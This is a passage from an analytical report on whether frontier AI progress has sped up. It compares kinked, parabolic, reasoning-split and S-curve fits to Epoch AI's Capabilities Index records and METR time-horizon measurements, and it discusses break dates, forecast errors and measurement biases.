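| Slope before the break (points a year) | 6 | 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 13 | 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| Break date | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

Rebuilding the series from each resample is better than resampling the finished series, because a weaker model can replace a missing record holder. It still biases the frontier downward, since a resample can omit the best model of a period but cannot add a better one. Without GPT-4's first version, for example, the best remaining dated score from 2023 is 121.9, almost four points lower. As Epoch AI describes them, neither procedure varies the ECI scores within their uncertainty intervals, so neither fully accounts for the wide uncertainty about the early models.

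Resampling a break date also poses a theoretical problem. Seijo and Sen (2011), in *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap*, argue that the two usual ways of resampling a regression fail to give valid intervals for the date of a jump. Drawing from a smoothed version of the data works, and so does drawing samples smaller than the original. Their result does not carry over directly to Epoch AI's kink, where the two lines meet.

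However, Epoch AI assumed without testing that the lines meet. In *Robust Inference for Threshold Regression Models*, Hidalgo, Lee and Seo (2017) study the case in which an analyst does not know whether a break is a jump or a kink. If the break is a kink but the fitted model also allows a jump, the error in the estimated date shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. They recommend using the bootstrap to test each candidate date and keeping the dates that pass.

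### A change of speed, not necessarily a sudden one

Epoch AI noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The best break date is five months before the first reasoning model, and even the end of the interval is more than three weeks before it. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because a kinked line cannot jump. If they had raised scores abruptly in September 2024, the fitted line would probably have steepened earlier to meet the higher scores.

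The interval for the date of the bend covers 17 months, so a change that took many months is also consistent with the records. The same is true of the shorter record from GPT-4 onward, since a gradual bend during the long gap after GPT-4 would fit that record as well as a sharp one.

The December analysis compared the kink only with a straight line, so its result is evidence that the rate of progress changed, but not that it changed suddenly. Epoch AI said it had not tested smooth exponential growth and left this for later work, which it published in April 2026.

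The 17 scores provide little evidence about whether the change was sudden, because a parabola's AICc is almost as low as the kink's. The parabola's slope rises steadily from about 6 points a year in December 2021 to about 16 in November 2025. The parabola fits less closely than the kink but has one fewer parameter. The kink's AICc is lower by 1.0 if the variance isn't counted as a parameter and by 0.3 if it is, equivalent to evidence ratios of 1.6 and 1.2 in the kink's favor.

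Forecasts would not have quickly distinguished the two curves either. For November 2026, a year after the last record, the kink gives a score of about 170 and the parabola gives nearly 172. That gap is smaller than the typical distance of the records from either curve.

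## Eight curves tested by forecast on four measures

A kink and a parabola fitted the 17 ECI records of December 2025 almost equally well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared more curves, this time by how well they forecast later scores. It also used three measures besides the ECI, because a speed-up that appears on several measures is less likely to be a quirk of one.

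### The measures and the curves

Epoch AI extended the ECI back to March 2022 by adding its older score for GPT-3.5. The second measure was the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was the mathematics index, which draws on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of the AIME school competition and MathArena, a collection of contest results.

The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, in which a model writes code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Guessing earns some credit on these problems, and a score of 100% is impossible on some. Epoch AI therefore rescaled each accuracy so that the guessing rate became 0% and the highest achievable score became 100%. If guessing scores 10% and the highest achievable score is 90%, an accuracy of 70% becomes 75%.

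Its eight curves included the line, kink, parabola, exponential and hyperbola, and a form of jump plus kink that it called the reasoning split, with one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The other two were new:

- The log-augmented line, y = a + t(b + c ln t), accelerates very slowly. Its slope rises by the same amount each time the elapsed time doubles, so it gains as much between years 2 and 4 as between years 1 and 2.
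- The power law, y = a + b(t + t₀)^p with p above 1, is a parabola when p = 2 and accelerates faster when p is larger.

Epoch AI did not let the parabola or the log-augmented line bend downward and included no S-curve, so only the two broken lines could represent a slowdown. Epoch AI also left out a curve that jumps without changing slope, which matters for WeirdML.

Epoch AI prepared each measure in four ways: as the record series, as two daily versions of that series, and as "named releases", which kept the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set a record. The broad conclusions were the same in all four, though the four are not independent because they start from the same scores.

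### The results

The reasoning split had the lowest average forecast error over six months on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. In its fits, reasoning models start with a one-time jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. Several smooth accelerating curves also did well on each measure, and some overtook the winner when Epoch AI removed a single model or a block of days. Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but that it could not determine the growth rate precisely.

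On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI suggested two possible reasons. Developers have not focused their recent training on conditions like the benchmark's, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. The index also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

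WeirdML's creator has published a second history of the same benchmark. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into lengths of human working time and finds that the horizon doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. The individual estimates look less like one line than like a jump:

| Period | Growth in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2023 to June 2024) | 24 minutes to 1.9 hours | 5.3 months |
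| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview (June to September 2024) | 1.9 to 6.2 hours | 1.8 months |
| o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6 (September 2024 to February 2026) | 6.2 to 37.7 hours | 6.5 months |

The horizon of o1-preview was about twice as long as the earlier trend implied, and growth afterwards was no faster than before. A jump without a kink would describe this well, but Epoch AI did not test one. The evidence is weak because GPT-4's 95% interval runs from 4 to 51 minutes, so the first doubling time could be from about 2.5 to 10 months.

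### How the reasoning split makes its forecasts

The earliest cutoffs for the ECI and the time horizon came before any reasoning model existed, so the split had no data for its reasoning line. Epoch AI does not explain how it made the split's forecasts in that case. The natural choice is to extend the non-reasoning line, which makes the split identical to the straight line. One reasoning model is enough to set the reasoning line's level but not its slope. The problem hardly affects the mathematics index or WeirdML, whose first cutoffs were September 2024 and January 2025.

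Repeating the ECI test shows how much these early windows matter. Epoch AI's September 2026 data contain 18 records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Adding GPT-3.5's score of 118.6 gives a series close to the one tested in April. The table shows the root-mean-square error, in ECI points, of forecasts for all records in the six months after each cutoff.

| Last record in the fit | Line | Parabola | Reasoning split |
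|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 9.3 | 9.3 | – |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 9.4 | 7.2 | – |
| o1, December 2024 | 8.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| o3, April 2025 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
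| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Average from December 2024 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The ranking matches Epoch AI's, with the split first, a smooth curve not far behind and the single line last. If the split falls back on the single line in the first two windows, its average error over all thirteen is 3.0, compared with 3.5 for the parabola. No curve fitted in June 2024 predicted o1's score. The best parabola at that date bent slightly downward, so Epoch AI's rule replaced it with a straight line.

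The split's first real forecast was poor. It was based on only two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, which were six points and three months apart, so its line rose by 23 points a year. It predicted 153.7 for o3-pro, which scored 147.5. The parabola was much closer, at 149.0, but the split forecast more accurately than the parabola as soon as a third reasoning model was available.

The parabola's result depends heavily on GPT-3.5. Without that score, the parabola's average error from December 2024 onward rises from 2.7 to 5.2, while the line's error falls from 5.3 to 3.0. The history then begins with GPT-4 and a nearly flat year, so the parabola bends sharply to reach o1 and overshoots afterwards. The split's error does not change, because from December 2024 onward it forecasts the next record using only reasoning models.

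In the record series, no non-reasoning model set a record after o1-mini, so sorting models by type gives the same result as sorting them by date. The split is then a jump plus kink with its break fixed at September 2024. With named releases, the two types overlap in time, so forecasting with the split requires knowing whether each future model will be a reasoning model, while the other curves require only its release date.

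An analyst in December 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, but only by setting aside almost three years of records based on two scores. Epoch AI chose this division afterwards, so a fair comparison would also include divisions that looked promising in 2024 but proved wrong. For example, a company might have changed its training method or model size without changing the trend.

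### How fast were the older models improving?

In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate trends for 13 reasoning records and 10 non-reasoning ones, with slopes of 14.2 and 6.4 points a year. The first slope is well determined, but the second depends largely on GPT-4.

The non-reasoning record barely rose in the year after GPT-4, then gained 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5. A straight line fits this history badly. It is 3.2 points too low for GPT-4, 2.7 too high for Claude 3 Opus and 2.1 too low for GPT-4.5, the pattern expected when a record bends upward.

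Leaving out GPT-4 raises the non-reasoning slope to 10.8 points a year, so reasoning models improve only 1.3 times as fast. The jump only rises from 4.7 points to 4.9. Even with GPT-4 included, moving its score from the bottom to the top of its 90% interval lowers the non-reasoning slope from 8.8 to 4.7 points a year.

So non-reasoning models were already improving quickly in 2024, some months before o1-mini. That agrees with April 2024, the best-fitting date for the December 2025 kink. It also weakens the case that reasoning alone caused the steeper slope, but not the case that reasoning caused the jump.

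Epoch AI's sorting rule ends the non-reasoning series early. It classifies every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. Kimi K2 therefore counts as a reasoning model, even though the Chinese company Moonshot released it in July 2025, four months before a separate "Thinking" version. Kimi K2 scored 140.6, which would have been a new record in the non-reasoning series, 2.7 points above Epoch AI's line and within a point of the steeper line fitted without GPT-4.

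Kimi K2 came after the first reasoning models, however, and its developers could have borrowed training methods from them. Epoch AI acknowledges that the categories are not cleanly separated. Over the same few months, developers began to give models more computing power for answering questions, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning, so fitting one line to each category cannot separate the effects of these changes.

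### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning may explain why AI progress in mathematics and programming sped up. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt needs a score so that the successful ones can be reinforced. A program can check numerical answers or run code thousands of times at little cost. Judging a legal argument or a business plan takes a person, or another model whose judgement may be wrong.

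The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of tasks whose results are easy to check, and developers have deliberately worked on these tasks. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. The three measures are also not independent, because they score the same generation of models on largely the same skills.

WeirdML complicates this explanation, because a program scores its results too, yet Epoch AI found no acceleration there. Fast progress may require developers to train models under similar conditions, in addition to automatic checking. Progress is uneven even between the two favoured subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model's index scores at release as 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Epoch AI puts these subject scores on the same scale as the general index,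 so the gap equals about five months of progress at the recent pace.

There is much less evidence about other kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Those results cover only one date, so finding out whether progress on such work has sped up would require comparable tests going back to 2023 or earlier.

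### Is the reasoning line straight?

The 13 reasoning records lie close to their line, with a scatter of about 1.2 points. This close fit doesn't rule out smooth acceleration, under which the slope should have kept rising, because a gentle curve is hard to tell from a line over 21 months.

A parabola fitted to the 13 records steepens by 2.6 points a year each year. The standard error is 2.5, assuming independent residuals, so a constant slope is quite possible. The parabola fitted to the December 2025 records steepened at almost the same rate, about 2.5, so the new records are as compatible with that curve continuing as with a constant slope. Between September 2024 and June 2026, that curve would always be within 0.7 points of the best straight line, which is about half the scatter.

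The 95% range for the yearly change in slope runs from about −3 to +8 points. At the upper end, the slope would have tripled in 21 months, from roughly 7 to 21 points a year. A hyperbola or exponential that steepened much faster than that would not fit.

The line also looks straight in large part because of its first record, o1-mini. o1 beat o1-mini by six points within about three months, and this fast early rise hides the later steepening. Without o1-mini, the estimated yearly increase in slope is 8.2 points, with a standard error of 2.8, which would be fairly strong evidence of acceleration if someone had planned beforehand to leave that model out.

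If records keep arriving at the same rate, the standard error will halve when the series is about a third longer, around the end of 2026. Until then, a trend that stays straight will rule out only the faster kinds of smooth acceleration.

The records do provide evidence against an early slowdown. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers said in early 2025 that they could not keep increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning so quickly. If this rapid increase was the main cause of the steep slope, the slope should have fallen once the increase ended, but it had not fallen by June 2026.

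Only two of the records are newer than the April study, and they do not show which curve forecasts better. Fitted to the records up to March 2026, the reasoning line forecasts 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, and 161.1 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The parabola that starts with GPT-3.5 forecasts 162.0 and 164.7, so it is closer for the first model and further off for the second.

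### The records of autumn 2026

Two more records followed the September update. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Epoch AI's published trend reaches 169 only in December 2026, and at the same slope it would reach 174 only in April 2027.

For 9 November, the trend predicts 167.9, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164.4 to 173.9, so Claude Fable 5.2's score is at the upper edge. A parabola fitted to all 19 records from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5 predicts 173.0 for the same day, one point below the actual score. This is the best evidence so far for preferring smooth acceleration to the reasoning split, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. A new jump or a second kink would fit the score equally well.

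The score is not fully comparable with the older trend either. Epoch AI had just moved the index to a Bayesian method, which Barry (2026) presents in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. New benchmark results also move scores, because every update refits all the models together (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 when Lee wrote about it to 169 by November, a change half as large as the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the trend.

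### One frontier, several companies

The frontier may also obscure breaks that occurred at different dates in different companies. In a November 2026 post to the ongoing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that only OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2024. On this account, Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025, and the frontier followed OpenAI while OpenAI was ahead, then Anthropic.

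Epoch AI's September data support the first part. OpenAI's best score rose by only 2.9 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It then jumped 7.6 points in five weeks, with o1-mini. The trend also had a large kink there, as the company's record rose by about 16 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro.

Anthropic's record has no such kink in 2024. It rose by 12 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 13.5 points a year from then until Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Most of the second gain was a jump of 7.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model on Epoch AI's list, which was not followed by a lasting change of slope.

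The later speed-up has two competing explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report estimating that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI systems helping with AI research. If so, better models should keep speeding up the research that produces their successors. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, which would make the doubling a one-time change of slope that OpenAI has already been through.

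The size of Anthropic's break depends on where the record ends. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, the company's best score rose by 16 points a year. Including Claude Fable 5, released twelve days later, raises the rate to 22 points a year.

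## METR time horizons: kink, steady acceleration or S-curve

METR's time horizons start with GPT-2 in February 2019, almost three years before the ECI records, so they cover more of the slower growth before 2024. Analysts have fitted kinks, smooth accelerating curves and S-curves to them. The curves give fairly similar horizons for recent models, but one levels off below four hours and another reaches 125 years of human work around the end of 2029.

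### From task results to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, from early 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

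METR models the chance that an AI succeeds at a task of length t as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The same curve gives the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

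According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a slope β of about 0.81, at which GPT-5 would succeed at 86% of 15-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the record models' horizons against release date. This second fit treats every horizon as exact. The table lists some of the horizons and the doubling time since the previous row.

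| Release | Model | 50% horizon | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 2.4 seconds | – |
| May 2020 | davinci-002 | 8.9 seconds | 248 |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36.3 seconds | 323 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | about 4 minutes | 134 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 39 minutes | 192 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 107 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 197 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 101 |
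| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 56 |

The first three horizons are from *AI Doubling Rate*, a page that reproduces METR's original data. The later ones come from several editions of METR's measurements. For o3, a later version of Kwa and colleagues' paper reports a horizon of 110 minutes instead of 92. The doubling times shorten overall, but they vary too much from row to row for the table alone to show when growth sped up, or whether it did so all at once.

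### The faster trend since 2024

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues had already noticed faster growth from 2024 onward. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Either a kink partway through 2024 or a trend that steepened a little every year would produce this sequence.

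METR's January 2026 update made the recent trend even steeper. For the same models, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the original tasks and 89 days with the enlarged suite, according to METR (2026). The update lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Even with the smaller GPT-4 reduction, the growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 2.4 times as large as before, or one and a quarter extra doublings in less than two and a half years.

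METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The 89-day figure lies within the confidence interval of the older estimate, but this offers limited reassurance because the interval describes the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so the change should have moved the result less.

By May 2026 the enlarged suite was also too easy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. On 20 November 2026 METR published a new round of measurements with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the exponential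 trend continues. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days.

The next table uses these figures for a rough forecast test, extending several trends from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes to the date of the November update.

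| Doubling time | Source of the trend | Forecast for 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, since 2019 | 16 hours |
| 109 days | METR's original tasks, since 2024 | 48 hours |
| 89 days | Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 80 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, which is closest to the forecast from the 109-day trend. GPT-6 Astra came out some weeks before the update, so all three forecasts are slightly too high for it. The result fits the faster growth since 2024 better than the long-run trend. There is no sign that growth has kept accelerating, as a smooth curve would require, because the doubling time of 110 days is no shorter than the one METR measured a year earlier with the original tasks.

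The test has two weaknesses. Most human times in the new suite are estimates, and the starting point is uncertain. If Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon had been 12 hours, the seven-month trend would also have reached 40 hours.

A forecast made beforehand supports the same conclusion. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the prediction to allow for a faster recent trend. The November figure is at about the 80th percentile of that forecast.

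### Errors that can look like acceleration

A 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is well within its 95% interval, which Thomas Kwa of METR gives as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The usual error for older models is a factor of about two in either direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks.

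Random errors add noise to a trend but don't change its shape. Errors that grow with the horizon raise the newest points most, which makes the trend look like it is accelerating. A March 2026 METR analysis found several such errors.

A mistake in METR's software made every success curve slightly too shallow. It lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, which steepened the trend. When METR corrected it on 3 March 2026, recent horizons fell by up to 20%. The 89-day doubling time dates from before the correction. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, so a doubling time measured over two years would rise only from 89 to about 93 days.

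The logistic curve causes another distortion. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails at tasks that take a person only a few minutes. The curve can fit these failures only by sloping more gently, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

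Noise in the task lengths has a similar effect. In noisy data, the most extreme values are usually exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and made little difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5. The extrapolation is very uncertain, but a correction that shortens only the last few horizons would remove some of the bend.

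Kwa relays a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR systematically misjudges the length of the longer tasks, most of which have no human times, it may also misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

The average slope is much more secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks whose length was only guessed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though some raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look too short, but the analysis could not test the effect of this.

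Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty, as described in the first section, but this probably affects the shape of METR's published series less than it first appears to. Models from GPT-4 to late 2024 had horizons in that range, which is also where analysts place the kink. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so any bend in METR's series also appears in the abilities.

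### Two segments and a break in 2024

An analysis on the online forum LessWrong tested for a kink by fitting a single straight line and a two-segment line to the logarithms of the record horizons. The two-segment line had the better BIC. The author then repeated both fits a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points.

| Percentile of the break date | Date |
|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 (start of January 2023) |
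| 25th | 2024.14 (late February 2024) |
| 50th | 2024.31 (late April 2024) |
| 75th | 2024.35 (early May 2024) |
| 95th | 2024.36 (mid-May 2024) |

The median is within a few weeks of the ECI's best-fitting break, 8 April 2024. The two dates are not independent evidence, because many of the same models set the records on both measures.

The author produced these percentiles for a commenter who had used broken-line regression and expected the date to vary by several months. The commenter was surprised that half of the dates fall within an eleven-week span. The range is lopsided, ending abruptly in May 2024 but stretching back 16 months before that. One reason is that only five of the 15 record models that Ge and colleagues list up to November 2025 are from before 2024, so removing one or two of them can change the first segment a good deal.

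Removing a fifth of the points also makes the break date look more certain than it is, because any two of the reduced datasets share most of their points. For a simple average, the spread across such datasets is only half the true standard error. A break date behaves less regularly than an average, but its real uncertainty is probably also wider than the range between these percentiles.

Other commenters objected to the comparison itself. One pointed out that a second segment can always improve the fit, for instance by running through the last point. The author replied that BIC penalises the extra parameters, which is true, but the ordinary penalty does not fully account for a search over break dates.

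The same commenter called BIC somewhat arbitrary and suggested starting from explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, then updating them with the marginal likelihoods. If BIC is used to approximate the marginal likelihoods, the two-segment model would need a BIC 2.8 lower than the single line's to make the odds even.

The cause of the break is also uncertain. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, almost five months after the median estimate of the break date, and several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster segment. Some commenters suggested that developers had begun reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they used it to produce long chains of reasoning, and cited Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming for its time. The author later drew separate lines for models with and without built-in reasoning, this time including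 models that had set no record, and took the result as good evidence that reasoning explained the change.

A second forum post estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author fitted both two segments and a parabola to the log horizons, and expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing budgets.

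At those growth rates, a parabola is hard to tell from a kink. Suppose horizons grew threefold a year from early 2019, then tenfold a year from April 2024 until early 2026, with evenly spaced records. The parabola closest to this kinked line typically differs from it by a factor of 1.24, and by at most a factor of 1.65, at the break. Both differences are smaller than the usual twofold error in a horizon.

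### Smooth curves fitted to the task results

The two-segment analysis, like METR's own trend, treats each horizon as a known number. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) instead fits a Bayesian model directly to the passes and fails. The model uses item response theory, like the ECI, and assigns each AI an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of human time, but tasks of the same length may differ. Ability is a function of release date, and the model estimates the shape of that function together with each AI's ability, so uncertainty about the abilities carries over into the forecasts.

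Moss tried four curves for ability:

- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon
- a parabola
- a power law, which can bend either up or down
- a saturating curve, which levels off like an S-curve

On the Time Horizon 1.1 data, their ELPD-LOO scores differed by at most about 6 points. Their forecasts differed by years.

| Curve | One-month horizon, mean date | 125-year horizon, mean date | 125-year horizon, 95% interval |
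|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Parabola | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

Going from a time horizon of one month to one of 125 years takes between ten and eleven doublings. On the straight line, these take 46 months, at a steady 4.3 months each. On the parabola, they take 25 months, at an average of 2.4 months each. The saturating curve has no row in the table because it almost never reaches one month.

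The scores were likely to be close, because leaving out single task results hardly tests the long-run trend. The data gave some evidence about the direction of any bend. The fitted power law curved upward, so Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential, at least with that curve. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, like the hyperbola of the first section. The estimate of that date barely moved from its prior, because the results contained almost no information about it.

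All of the intervals are too narrow, as Moss points out, because the model takes the human times as exact.

Moss did not fit a kink because the version 1.1 data METR had posted began at roughly the time of the supposed break, so there was no earlier segment to fit. Thomas Kwa replied that METR had horizons back to 2019, and doubted that most of the curves would fit them. Kwa guessed that the straight line and a power law that bends slightly upward would fit the whole period best.

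Moss then combined the old data with the new and refitted all four curves. The scores were even closer, within about 3 points, although the older AI models added a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. Moss still left out a broken line because each fit takes a long time to run. Moss thought using only the newer data was acceptable and probably preferable, since those data start at about the well-known kink.

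Dropping everything before 2024 because the trend changed there already assumes a kink, and Moss's straight line is then the second segment of a kinked trend. The July 2032 date is therefore close to what a kinked model would forecast. In the parabola and the power law, growth instead keeps accelerating after 2024. Neither the scores on the new data nor those on the combined data compare a kink with a smooth curve over the whole record.

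### An S-curve fitted in minutes

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which gave the opposite forecast. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes is fastest, was 6 June 2025, so on this curve progress had already begun to slow. They presented it as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as their own forecast.

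They minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR used logarithms. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27.4, compared with 339.9 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Nearly all of this difference comes from the most recent models. If a curve gave GPT-2, davinci-002, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a horizon of zero, the four misses would add less than a tenth to the S-curve's total squared error. A 50-minute miss on one recent model would account for about half of the exponential's total.

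The S-curve gives those early models horizons close to zero. A logistic reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. The record models released on either side of that date were o3, at 92 minutes, and Grok 4, at 110. Because the curve's typical miss is small, its ceiling is about twice those horizons, or between about 3 and 3.7 hours. If the ceiling is 3.4 hours and the curve passes through o1's 39 minutes in December 2024, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of 19 seconds, about a twelfth of the measured value. Its horizon for GPT-2 is more than ten thousand times too short, although the error is only 0.04 minutes.

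The proportional growth rate of a logistic curve with a floor of zero is highest at the start and falls from then on, so the curve can never speed up on a log scale. If horizons really began to double faster in 2024, no such curve can describe the whole record, whatever its ceiling.

The researchers judged the fit on the same 15 horizons they had used to make it, which they name as a main limitation of their work. A logistic has three parameters and METR's exponential has two, so the closer fit is partly due to the extra parameter.

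### The ceiling and the horizons measured since

METR's next measurement, published in December 2025, was above the S-curve's ceiling. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. This alone is weak evidence against the S-curve, because the estimate's 95% interval extends down to 1 hour 49 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is a more serious problem for the S-curve. But that estimate and the curve's ceiling come from different task suites, and the newer suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same amount puts it at about 5.3 hours, the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's interval. METR also found that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes with only the unpublished tasks, and to 5 hours 20 minutes after an adjustment for noisy task lengths. In March 2026, a ceiling of five or six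 hours was still defensible, but only by taking the lowest of METR's estimates.

Faisal reports a time horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, more than seven times the S-curve's adjusted ceiling. The newest suite relies mostly on estimated human times, but an error large enough to explain that gap would be far larger than any METR has found so far. This S-curve's ceiling was therefore too low. The measurements do not rule out an S-curve with a later inflection point, because its early part would look just like the exponential.

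Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which the new horizons test less severely. It multiplies the contributions of two technologies:

h = g × b × (1 + c × r)

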